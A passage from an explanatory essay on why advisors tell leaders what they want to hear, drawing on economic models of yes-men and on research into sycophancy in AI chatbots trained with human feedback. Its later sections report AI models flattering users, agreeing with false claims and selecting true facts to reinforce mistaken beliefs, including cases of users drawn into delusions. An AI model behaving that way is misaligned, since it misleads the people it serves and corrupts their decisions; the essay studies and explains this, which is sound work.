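Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A flat salary gives workers no reason to guess what the boss thinks, but it also gives them less reason to work hard. The pressure to conform makes firms less efficient and tends to centralize their decisions, since a boss gains less by consulting people who just agree. In Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations*, firms whose supervisors have favorites also make pay less sensitive to performance, and they hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules even though they know the rules will sometimes give the wrong result.

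Prendergast's result depends on nobody learning the truth later. If someone will count the barges once a canal opens, the leader can pay the advisor for accuracy instead. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, modeled employees competing for promotion and likewise found that they become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterward. The risk is high with a canal, because it may take ten years to build and the leader may have left office by then.

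The result also depends on which contracts the firm can write. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue against Prendergast that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the canal example, the leader might do this by asking for the advisor's own reading and the hint separately, averaging them, and paying according to how close the average came to the leader's reading. The advisor would then lose nothing by truthfully writing down 10 and 20. In practice, few officials would want to put in writing what the private secretary had told them about the leader's views.

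A simpler remedy, which Han Fei and Bacon recommended to kings, is for the boss to say nothing until the worker has reported. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men do the opposite and make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that managers look foolish to their own bosses when all their subordinates disagree with them, so they make sure their subordinates know what to agree with. A head of government has no boss in that sense, but their party and parliament would notice a divided cabinet.

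People may also like being agreed with. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose one of three workers for a higher payment. The manager could see each worker's performance on a task and their opinions on artistic taste and public policy, which had nothing to do with the task. When workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's, most did. Some people like to conform, so the researchers also ran a version in which chance decided who got the money. Comparing the two versions showed that most of the conformity was strategic.

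Workers who had done badly at the task moved further toward the manager's opinion. This was reasonable, because although most managers rewarded performance, a significant proportion also rewarded agreement. Managers rewarded agreement less when they knew workers could fake it. Tying managers' pay to the workers' output made them care more about performance, but they still favored people who agreed with them. In Prendergast's model, better measurement would solve the problem, but these managers had a measure of performance and still gave weight to agreement.

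### Looking well informed

A leader can reward agreement simply by judging which advisors are competent. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modeled readers who don't know how good a newspaper is. These readers think better of the paper when its reports match what they already expected. Their reasoning is sound, because good papers are right more often and the readers' expectations are their best guess at the truth. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

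The same logic applies to advisors. Suppose a leader is 80 percent sure that a canal will succeed. The leader thinks the advisor is equally likely to be an expert, who always knows the answer, or a guesser, who tosses a coin. As far as the leader can tell, an expert has an 80 percent chance of predicting success and a guesser has a 50 percent chance. If the advisor predicts success, the leader's estimate of the chance that they are an expert rises from 50 to 62 percent. If the advisor predicts failure, it falls to 29 percent, even if they are an expert who knows that the canal will fail.

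Advisors have less reason to slant their predictions when the leader may learn the outcome. If the leader later sees the canal fail, an advisor who predicted failure has a 67 percent chance of being an expert, and one who predicted success must have been guessing. With these numbers, an expert who foresees failure and cares only about their reputation should report it if the leader has more than about a one-in-three chance of learning how the canal would have turned out. This assumes that the leader takes predictions at face value. A leader who expected slanting would give less credit for agreement. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets also slant less when readers get independent evidence about what happened, and competition between independently owned outlets can reduce the slant.

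Warnings have another disadvantage that these numbers don't include. If the leader listens to the warning and cancels the canal, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, so the advisor gets credit for being right only if the leader ignores the advice.

Advisors can also have an incentive to disagree. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person may defy an instruction in order to seem able, if nobody else knows how accurate their information is. A leader who admires independent minds may therefore attract advisors who object for show, like Plutarch's flatterers who scolded rich men about their furniture.

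### Looking unbiased

Advisors also worry about seeming biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, modeled an advisor who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but may still give misleading advice to avoid that impression.

In the model, the advisor gets a signal that is usually right about which of two states of the world is true. The decision maker doesn't know whether the advisor is honest or biased. A biased advisor wants the same decision whatever the facts. After acting, the decision maker learns the truth and revises their opinion of the advisor. Then the two face a new question.

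On the last question, an honest advisor has no reputation left to protect and tells the truth. How much this helps depends on how far the decision maker trusts the advisor. Suppose signals are right 90 percent of the time, the advisor recommends what a biased advisor would, and the decision maker initially thinks that option is 50 percent likely to be right. If the decision maker thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the advisor is honest, the recommendation raises that belief to 83 percent. If the chance of honesty is only 50 percent, it rises to 63 percent. Being useful later is therefore reason enough for an honest advisor to want a good reputation.

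Biased advisors recommend their favorite option more often than honest ones do, so recommending it always hurts the advisor's reputation somewhat, even if the recommendation turns out to be right. An honest advisor whose evidence supports that option therefore has a reason to recommend against it. If honest advisors care enough about the future, the decision maker can learn nothing from what any advisor says.

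Whether an advisor's wish to seem unbiased leads to catering depends on which bias the leader fears. Suppose the leader wants the canal but worries about agents of the mine owners, who want it built whatever it costs. An honest advisor who thinks the canal is sound may then talk it down, even though the leader would rather hear it praised. But if the leader suspects critics of working for the opposition or the railway, an honest advisor who knows how low the river runs has a reason not to mention it. A leader who treats objections as disloyalty creates this second situation, as in the French council in More's *Utopia*, where a man who praised a plan only faintly looked like a spy.

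Morris's honest advisor reasons rather like Han Fei's minister, who builds up favor now so that the ruler will listen later. In the model, this can do harm when every honest advisor does it. Leaders may still have reason to care about advisors' reputations, because biased advisors also tone down their advice to protect theirs, and over time the leader learns whom to trust. Morris found that any of these effects can be the largest, depending on the numbers used in the model.

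An honest advisor will speak up if today's decision matters much more than later ones, or if they are about to retire. It would also help if the leader could promise not to hold the advice against the advisor later. Machiavelli recommended such a promise, but it is hard to keep because the leader can't easily forget what the advice suggested about the advisor.

### Why rulers choose loyal advisors

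The models so far take the advisor as given, but a ruler also chooses whom to appoint. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a dictator might knowingly appoint a mediocre minister. A minister can betray the dictator to a rival, and a competent one is better at judging which rivals are likely to win.

Suppose a quarter of the people plotting against a dictator are strong and succeed 90 percent of the time, and the rest are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. A vizier approached by a plotter will join if the chance of success is above 50 percent. A competent vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he joins the strong ones. An incompetent vizier can't tell them apart and knows only that the average plot has a 30 percent chance, so he always stays loyal. He is no more devoted to the dictator than the competent vizier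 is, and would join a plot just as readily if he could tell that the plotter was strong.

Punishment doesn't solve the problem, because a dictator who has lost power can't punish anyone or deliver the rewards promised for loyalty. Weak and vulnerable dictators therefore have the most to gain from choosing a mediocre vizier. A leader who is secure in office, or whose ministers would gain nothing from a change of leader, can safely appoint competent people.

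Egorov and Sonin's model is about treason rather than briefings, so applying it to catering requires the further assumption that advisors who are good at judging a rival's chances are also good at judging a canal's. If so, a leader who selects for loyalty ends up with advisors who can't tell that the canal will fail and who praise it sincerely. Better pay or a promise of safety wouldn't improve their advice, because they already say what they think.

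### When silence should count as bad news

A suspicious leader can draw conclusions from what advisors leave out, a defense that works especially well against advisors who tell only the truth. In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people who can prove a fact but keep quiet about it often reveal it by their silence.

Suppose a study rates the canal's prospects from 1 to 5, and the leader considers each rating equally likely. The advisor knows the rating and wants the leader to think it is as high as possible. The advisor can show the leader the study or say nothing, but can't forge a rating.

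If the leader expected the average rating, 3, whenever an advisor stayed silent, an advisor with a 4 or a 5 would show the study. Silence would then mean a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an advisor with a 3 would show it too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an advisor with a 2 would also show it. Only an advisor with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, so a leader who hears nothing should conclude that the rating is 1.

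This reasoning holds only if the leader is sure that the advisor has the information. In that case, the selector and the avoider should fool nobody, because the leader knows what would be pleasant to hear and can take a flattering advisor's silence on any subject as a sign that the truth about it is unpleasant. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody has done the study. An advisor with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to show, and a leader who hears nothing will expect about 2.6. The avoider benefits from this doubt, since the leader can't tell whether the avoider has worked out that the canal will fail.

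The leader also has to know what to wonder about, which is hard without having read the file, and has to be willing to draw the conclusion, even when badly wanting a canal makes that difficult.

An advisor who also runs a project has more reason to keep quiet about its problems. If a canal's director gives an early warning and the leader cancels the canal, the director loses the bonus for completing it. The leader can pay for bad news instead, but rewarding people for reporting a failure weakens their reason to prevent one.

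An advisor's concern for reputation can also undo the result. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, put Morris's worried advisor in a setting like Grossman's and Milgrom's, where the advisor can hide a fact but not invent one. Suppose half of all advisors are honest and half secretly work for the railway. The railway's advisors look for evidence against the canal, so 60 percent of them have the figures on low summer water, compared with 20 percent of honest advisors. If everyone who had the figures showed them, an advisor who did so would have only a 25 percent chance of being honest, while one who said nothing would have a 67 percent chance. An honest advisor who cares enough about seeming honest will therefore hide the figures, even though the leader would want them. In one of Orzach's examples, the honest advisor, the biased advisor and the decision maker would all prefer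 the decision that the hidden fact supports.

The effect reverses if honest advisors are more likely than biased ones to have the information. Silence then looks suspicious, and if reputation matters enough, everybody discloses. A ministry could bring this about by having its own officials measure the river every month, so that knowing the water level would no longer suggest that someone had gone looking for problems.

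Orzach's other remedy is to have the advisor commit to disclosure before seeing the data. Refusing to commit then suggests bias, so honest and biased advisors both agree to it. Economists who run randomized trials sometimes make a similar commitment by filing a plan listing the outcomes they will report. Someone else, such as a journal with access to the data, has to hold them to it. A leader could likewise have the ministry list ten questions about the canal before any of the studies came back. If the briefing then answered only four, the leader could easily see that six answers were missing.

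### AI models trained on approval

Developers usually build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

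People who compare AI answers are in much the same position as Prendergast's boss. When they can't check whether an answer is true, they can only judge it by what they already think. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

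In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference for agreement can grow in training. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

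original probability × e^(βr)

where *r* is the answer's predicted approval score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user 70 percent of the time. If agreeing scores one point higher than correcting, the trained model agrees 54 percent of the time when β is 1 and 76 percent when β is 2. The raters' preference hasn't changed between the two cases. The developers have only pushed harder.

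With light training, agreement increases whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase it. The effect nearly disappears if the original model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks. Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers often did get higher approval scores in practice, and that the difference in scores predicted whether training would make a model agree more or less. Where a computer can check answers, as with mathematical proofs, training can reward correctness instead of approval, using an independent check that the boss in Prendergast's theory lacks.

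How strongly people prefer agreement is less clear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored answers from three collections of human comparisons on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Leaving out a relevant concern counted as more agreeable than a neutral answer but less agreeable than implied approval, so the scale covers avoidance as well as validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

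Much of the raters' preference for agreeable answers was reasonable, since the gaps were often largest where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. So it matters who the raters are and what developers ask them to do. These gaps count omission and open approval together, so they don't show how much raters reward silence alone.

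Developers also use AI models as raters, and the grading rules can explicitly reward silence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for admirable qualities such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model on rules for 20 such qualities, one at a time. It agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the rules favored the opposite quality. They had chosen these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Among qualities picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

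Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that approval is the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a measure that includes emotional validation and avoiding direct guidance, one model scored 53 percent after pretraining, 84 percent after fine-tuning and 88 percent after preference training.

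Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had mixed up deferring to a claim in the question with giving way when a user objects to an answer. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only been pretrained already deferred to a claim in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when a user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," these models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave way more often than the pretrained model it came from. When the user also named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

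The economists' explanation therefore only partly fits AI models. Training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, and it probably did in the GPT-4o update. But a model can also become sycophantic before anyone has rewarded it for pleasing them, by imitating text in which people defer to one another or example answers that are too agreeable. A young official might similarly learn to defer by reading a ministry's old memos.

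### Where the parallel breaks down

An AI model has no prospect of promotion or retirement, yet it still agrees with people who can do nothing for it. A leader can make a human advisor more candid by offering a secure job or a fixed salary, but these offers don't change a model's learned habit of agreeing.

Developers can change what they train a model to do, whereas a leader can't change a minister's ambitions. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement that developers can subtract from the approval score. The penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before, and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. It wouldn't remove sycophancy the model already had, which is most of it if Yang and colleagues are right. They recommend changing the training data at every stage, starting with pretraining.

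Hiding one's preferences is also easier with a model. Han Fei's ruler had to conceal his desires from his ministers all his life, but a leader who uses a chat model can start a new conversation and leave them out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, released between 2024 and early 2026, by putting a short profile of the user just before a question. The profile serves roughly the same purpose as the private secretary's remark. It raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

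The developer still has its own incentives. People often prefer sycophantic models, and Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when such models keep users engaged, while the users suffer most of the harm. A company that can remove the sycophancy may therefore lose money by doing so. Its position is a little like that of the advisor who knows about the river, but its decision affects the advice millions of people receive.

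## How selected truths mislead a careful listener

The leader who became 94 percent sure that the canal would succeed had mistaken four favorable findings for a fair sample. That happened in a single briefing, but leaders talk to the same advisors for years. What a leader says on Monday affects which facts an eager advisor brings on Tuesday, and those facts affect what the leader says on Wednesday.

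Chandra and colleagues modeled this loop to explain why some people come away from long conversations with AI chatbots convinced of outlandish things, such as that they have made a fundamental mathematical discovery. They gave the listener in their model flawless reasoning to see whether such beliefs would form even without careless thinking.

### The model

The listener is unsure about one yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the safety of vaccines as their example, but the canal works just as well. Suppose that it will in fact fail, and that the leader starts out thinking success and failure equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

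1. The leader voices a view, at random but in line with their confidence. A leader who is 70 percent sure of success says "it will succeed" 70 percent of the time and "it will fail" the other 30 percent.
2. The advisor privately sees two new facts about the canal. Each fact independently points the right way (here, toward failure) with probability 3/5 and the wrong way with probability 2/5.
3. The advisor reports one fact.
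4. The leader updates by Bayes' theorem and takes the new level of confidence into the next round.

An impartial advisor picks one of the two facts at random. A catering advisor gives whatever report will most strengthen the view the leader has just voiced, and in the basic version of the model may make it up. The factual sycophant has to report one of the two facts accurately, so if both are unwelcome, the leader hears unwelcome news.

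The catering rate is the share of rounds in which the advisor caters. In the other rounds, the advisor is impartial. The sycophant has no plan to get the canal built, and if the leader expresses doubt one morning, the sycophant supplies reasons for doubt.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven catering rates, from never to always. They counted a conversation as a failure if the listener ever became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood, since someone that sure might act on it. They chose these settings fairly arbitrarily, but found that the general pattern doesn't depend much on them.

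### One round by hand

Suppose the leader says, incorrectly, that the canal will succeed. An impartial advisor reports a favorable fact 40 percent of the time. An advisor who always caters reports one whenever either fact is favorable. Both facts are unfavorable with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 36 percent, so this advisor reports a true, favorable fact the other 64 percent of the time.

A naive leader, who thinks the advisor is impartial, gives a favorable fact a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because such a fact has a probability of 3/5 if the canal will succeed and 2/5 if it will fail. That would be right for a fact picked at random. A leader who knows that the advisor always caters has to consider how likely the advisor was to find anything favorable:

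| Report, after the leader has predicted success | Probability if the canal will succeed | Probability if it will fail | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable fact | 84% | 64% | 1.31 toward success |
| Unfavorable fact | 16% | 36% | 2.25 toward failure |

This leader should give welcome news less weight than a naive leader would, and unwelcome news more. The 2.25 is 1.5 squared because a catering advisor brings bad news only when both facts are bad, so a leader who hears one bad fact can infer that the other is bad too.

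With these corrections, the catering advisor is quite useful. While the leader wrongly predicts success, the odds on the truth grow by a factor of about 1.13 per round (geometric average), compared with 1.08 for an impartial advisor who picks a fact at random.

But the leader has to know a lot to make the corrections, including how many facts the advisor could choose from. An advisor with ten facts would almost always find a favorable one, so the right ratio for a favorable report would be only about 1.006. A leader who understood the advisor's habits perfectly, but thought there were two facts instead of ten, would still give every favorable report far too much weight.

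### How a small lead grows

The naive leader makes no corrections. How the conversation goes depends on how confident this leader already is, because confidence determines how often they voice each view. If the advisor always caters but never lies, the settings above imply the following:

| Leader's confidence that the canal will succeed | Share of reports that favor the canal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
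| 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 62% |

With an impartial advisor, the share is 40 percent throughout. At the start, the catering advisor's reports lean toward the truth just as much as an impartial advisor's, because the leader expresses hopes and doubts equally often and the advisor caters to both. Most naive leaders therefore end up believing the truth.

An unlucky start can mislead the leader. A leader who hears three more favorable facts than unfavorable ones becomes 77 percent confident, which is above the level at which favorable and unfavorable reports are equally common. From then on, most of the reports favor the canal, which makes the leader surer and leads to even more favorable reports. Once the favorable facts are twelve ahead, the leader is 99 percent sure.

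If conversations could go on forever, about 15 percent of naive leaders with this advisor would at some point become 99 percent sure of success, compared with about 0.8 percent of those with an impartial one. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers both figures slightly. If the advisor caters only half the time, the tipping point rises from 71 percent confidence to 92 percent. There is no tipping point if the advisor caters less than about 42 percent of the time, but catering still makes a long run of misleading facts more likely.

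### Naive and informed listeners

In the simulations, naive listeners did worst with an advisor who could invent facts. Failures rose with the catering rate and reached 50 percent when the advisor always catered. The reports then contained no information about the world, so listeners became sure of whichever view they happened to voice first. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found a failure rate of 44.5 percent when the advisor catered in 80 percent of rounds.

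Restricting the advisor to true facts reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. Failures still rose as the advisor catered more often, and they were significantly more common than with an impartial advisor even when it catered in only one round in ten.

Chandra and colleagues also tested an advisor who invented facts at random, ignoring what the listener had said. This advisor caused fewer failures than the one who invented facts to please the listener, at every catering rate above zero, so part of the damage comes from agreeing with the listener.

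The model also includes an informed listener, who knows how a sycophant chooses its reports but not how often this advisor caters. This listener starts by treating every catering rate as equally likely, and learns about the advisor and the world at the same time.

| | Advisor may invent facts | Advisor reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive listener | Failures rise with catering, to 50% | Failures rise with catering, but less |
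| Informed listener | Failures rise, then fall once catering is frequent | Failures rise with catering, and exceed those caused by inventions |

Selected truths are more effective than inventions at making informed listeners certain of something false. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selection is harder to detect. A sycophant that invents facts and always caters agrees with the listener in every round, which soon looks suspicious. A factual sycophant builds up a record of genuine disagreement, because it has to disagree whenever both facts are unwelcome. This happens in 36 percent of the rounds in which the listener voices the false view.

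Another likely reason is less alarming. A listener who catches an advisor inventing evidence stops learning from that advisor and stays near 50 percent, so they can't become 99 percent sure of anything. A listener with a truthful advisor keeps learning from real evidence, which occasionally misleads. The failure rate counts the listeners who are misled this way but not those who learn the truth.

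The failures are also rare. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that the charts for informed listeners run only to 1.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for naive ones. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) explains why with a theorem showing that if someone starts at even odds and interprets the evidence correctly, the chance that they will ever think the truth less than 1 percent likely is at most 1 in 99. This limit holds however the advisor selects the evidence. If the listener is unsure of the catering rate, the limit applies to the average over all the rates they consider possible, so the chance at a particular rate can be slightly higher.

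Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase in this risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. For a single leader, though, a risk of about 1 percent is close to what an impartial advisor would pose to a naive listener.

Few real people are as well informed as this listener. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe through conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks thought he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions kept growing. It is much easier to suspect a chatbot of sycophancy in general than to know that a particular welcome fact should be given a ratio of 1.31.

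Konigsberg also added a second listener, who later talks to the first for ten rounds and takes everything at face value. When the first listener's advisor always catered and could invent facts, the second listener was on average 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than with an impartial advisor. When the advisor catered using only true facts, the drop was just 1.6 points.

With an inventing advisor, informed first listeners passed on 85 to 95 percent as much of this distortion as naive ones did. Konigsberg thinks this is because their moderate errors are harder to notice. But the second listener in this model never looks for errors, so I think a simpler explanation is that both groups are equally uninformative on average. After talking to an advisor who always invents, informed listeners have learned nothing, while about half the naive ones are sure of the truth and half are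 sure of the falsehood. A minister who relies on the leader's account of the canal would still be better off with a leader who admits to not knowing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed listener to the judge in an economic model from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In the model, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which kind of investigation to run but must by law report the result in full.

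Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict only those 30. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge can work out that an incriminated defendant has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, and so convicts all 60.

The judge knows what the prosecutor is doing and makes no mistake in reasoning. Across the 100 cases, the judge's average belief in guilt is still 30 percent, because 60 defendants are at 50 percent and 40 are at zero. Bayes' theorem fixes that average, so the prosecutor can't raise it. But the prosecutor only needs to bring as many defendants as possible up to the level of belief at which the judge convicts. An advisor could do the same to a leader who will build a canal if it has a 50 percent chance of being sound. The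 advisor would commission a study that every sound canal passes and many unsound ones also pass, then report the result in full.

In both models, a listener can know the strategy and still be influenced by it. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and can't conceal a result once it is in, whereas the factual sycophant will agree with either view and conceals one of two facts every round.

The judge also loses nothing by listening. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge gets 30 convictions and 40 acquittals right, which is again 70. A more revealing investigation would have given the judge a chance to get the other 30 right.

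### Evidence drawn from the listener's own guess

An advisor can also cater to listeners by giving them examples of what they already expect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider an advisor who hears the listener's hypothesis and replies with the kind of data one would see if it were true. The listener mistakes these data for independent evidence and updates their beliefs accordingly.

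Batista and Griffiths prove that choosing facts to match listeners' predictions leaves their average belief unchanged. Suppose the leader is 70 percent sure that the canal will succeed, and that 60 percent of the facts about a successful canal are favorable, compared with 40 percent for a failing one. The leader predicts success 70 percent of the time, and the advisor replies with a fact drawn at random from those about a successful canal. The other 30 percent of the time, the advisor draws from the facts about a failing one. The leader therefore hears something favorable in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 percent of cases.

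A favorable fact raises the leader's confidence to 78 percent, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 61 percent. Weighted by how often each kind of fact occurs, the two confidence levels average exactly 70 percent. The calculation used no information about the real river, so nothing in it would move the average toward the truth.

The general proof takes one line. Write p(h) for the listener's belief in a hypothesis *h*, and p(d) for the probability the listener gives to seeing data *d*. The advisor draws data from whichever hypothesis the listener voices, and the listener voices each one in proportion to belief in it, so the data *d* arrive with probability p(d). The average updated belief is therefore

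Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The two p(d) terms cancel, and the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1.

Individual leaders' confidence moves away from 70 percent, however, because facts that fit a view make the leader surer of it and more likely to voice it again. After enough rounds, about 70 percent of these leaders will be nearly certain of success and 30 percent nearly certain of failure, whether or not the canal is sound. Listeners in Chandra and colleagues' model split the same way when the advisor always invents facts, with half of those who start at even odds ending up on each side. A factual sycophant does less harm because it has to choose from true facts about the canal.

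### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Each participant first saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a guess, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences for the second and third rounds.

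The researchers varied how the AI chose its sequences. For someone who had guessed "increases by two," a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both fit the true rule, so even the confirming AI gave people real examples of it.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
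| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the AI praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. There, 11.8 percent found the rule.

People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those using default GPT-5.1. This difference was statistically significant, although the researchers hadn't listed the comparison among their advance hypotheses. Comparing confirming with disconfirming examples isolates catering best, but that difference of 5.7 points was not significant (p = 0.143). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that confirming examples are worse than disconfirming ones for finding the rule.

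Default GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than disconfirming examples, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths also conclude that default GPT-5.1 and the confirming AI had equivalent effects on discovery. However, their test treated differences of up to 11.9 points as equivalent, a margin larger than either group's entire discovery rate.

Oddly, random examples worked much better than examples chosen to contradict the guess. One possible reason is that a contradicting example such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increases by equal steps," so a participant can switch to a similar wrong guess. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 would rule out both.

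Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 percent of participants in the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. If the people who quit were the confused ones, random examples would look more helpful than they were. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the random group's discovery rate would still be roughly 25 percent if every missing participant had failed. The researchers also departed from their advance plan by recovering partial answers from people who quit and changing both the statistical test for discovery and the AI model that marked the guesses.

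The results for confidence are stronger. Among people who never found the rule, those who saw confirming examples became 10.5 points more confident, while those who saw disconfirming ones became 15.8 points less confident. The most informative examples were also the most discouraging, so an advisor who wanted to please would have avoided them.

### One source, no feedback and a fixed habit

Both models give the listener only one source of information. Suppose the naive leader also hears one randomly chosen fact from the river engineer each round and gives it the same weight as the advisor's. If the advisor always caters but never lies, the tipping point moves from 71 percent confidence to 92 percent. With two such engineers, it disappears. Regularly hearing from one independent expert therefore provides partial protection, at least for a leader who doesn't discount the advisor.

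The models also assume an endless supply of new evidence, but a real file eventually runs out of favorable facts. Hearing about the cheap loan for the tenth time shouldn't make anyone more confident. A leader who counts each repetition as new evidence is making a mistake that the ideal reasoners in these models never make.

Nothing outside the conversation corrects the listener either. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a more general model with two stable opinions, one of them delusional. The outcome depends partly on how genuine a person's sources are, and also on the person's biases and love of flattery. People using real AI may do better than the listeners in these models, since Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that the information in AI advice generally outweighed its sycophancy. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a recipe will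 find out at dinner whether the advice was good. A lack of feedback is more realistic for the canal, because no barges will use it for ten years.

Finally, the advisor caters at a fixed rate. Konigsberg calls this a limitation, because an AI model's rate depends on its training. Human advisors can also choose when to cater. An advisor might be frank about a hundred speeches and timetables and cater only about the canal. An informed leader who expected a single fixed rate would conclude from the frank remarks that this advisor hardly ever caters. The leader would therefore weigh each favorable fact about the canal at nearly the full ratio of 1.5.

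## What experiments show about flattery and one-sided advice

The listeners in those models respond only to evidence. Real people also enjoy praise, dislike correction and sometimes notice what an advisor is trying to do, so we need experiments to find out whether catering changes what they believe or do.

### Flattery between people

Psychologists use the word ingratiation for praising people, agreeing with them or doing them favors in order to be liked. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of many earlier studies. Ingratiation generally worked, but it increased people's liking for the ingratiator more than it improved their opinion of that person's work. It worked less well when the motive was obvious, and less well on superiors than on equals or subordinates.

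Seeing the motive doesn't remove the whole effect, though. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Chan and Sengupta (2010) gave people a leaflet in which a new clothing store praised their sense of style and invited them to shop there. Readers could see why the store was praising them, and they rated the store lower for it when they had time to think. Their hurried ratings were more favorable and predicted their later behavior better than their considered ratings. A leader who correctly gives the validator's praise no weight may therefore still feel a little fonder of the canal. But choosing a clothing store is a much smaller decision than building a canal, and a leader usually has longer to think about it.

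### How often AI models approve

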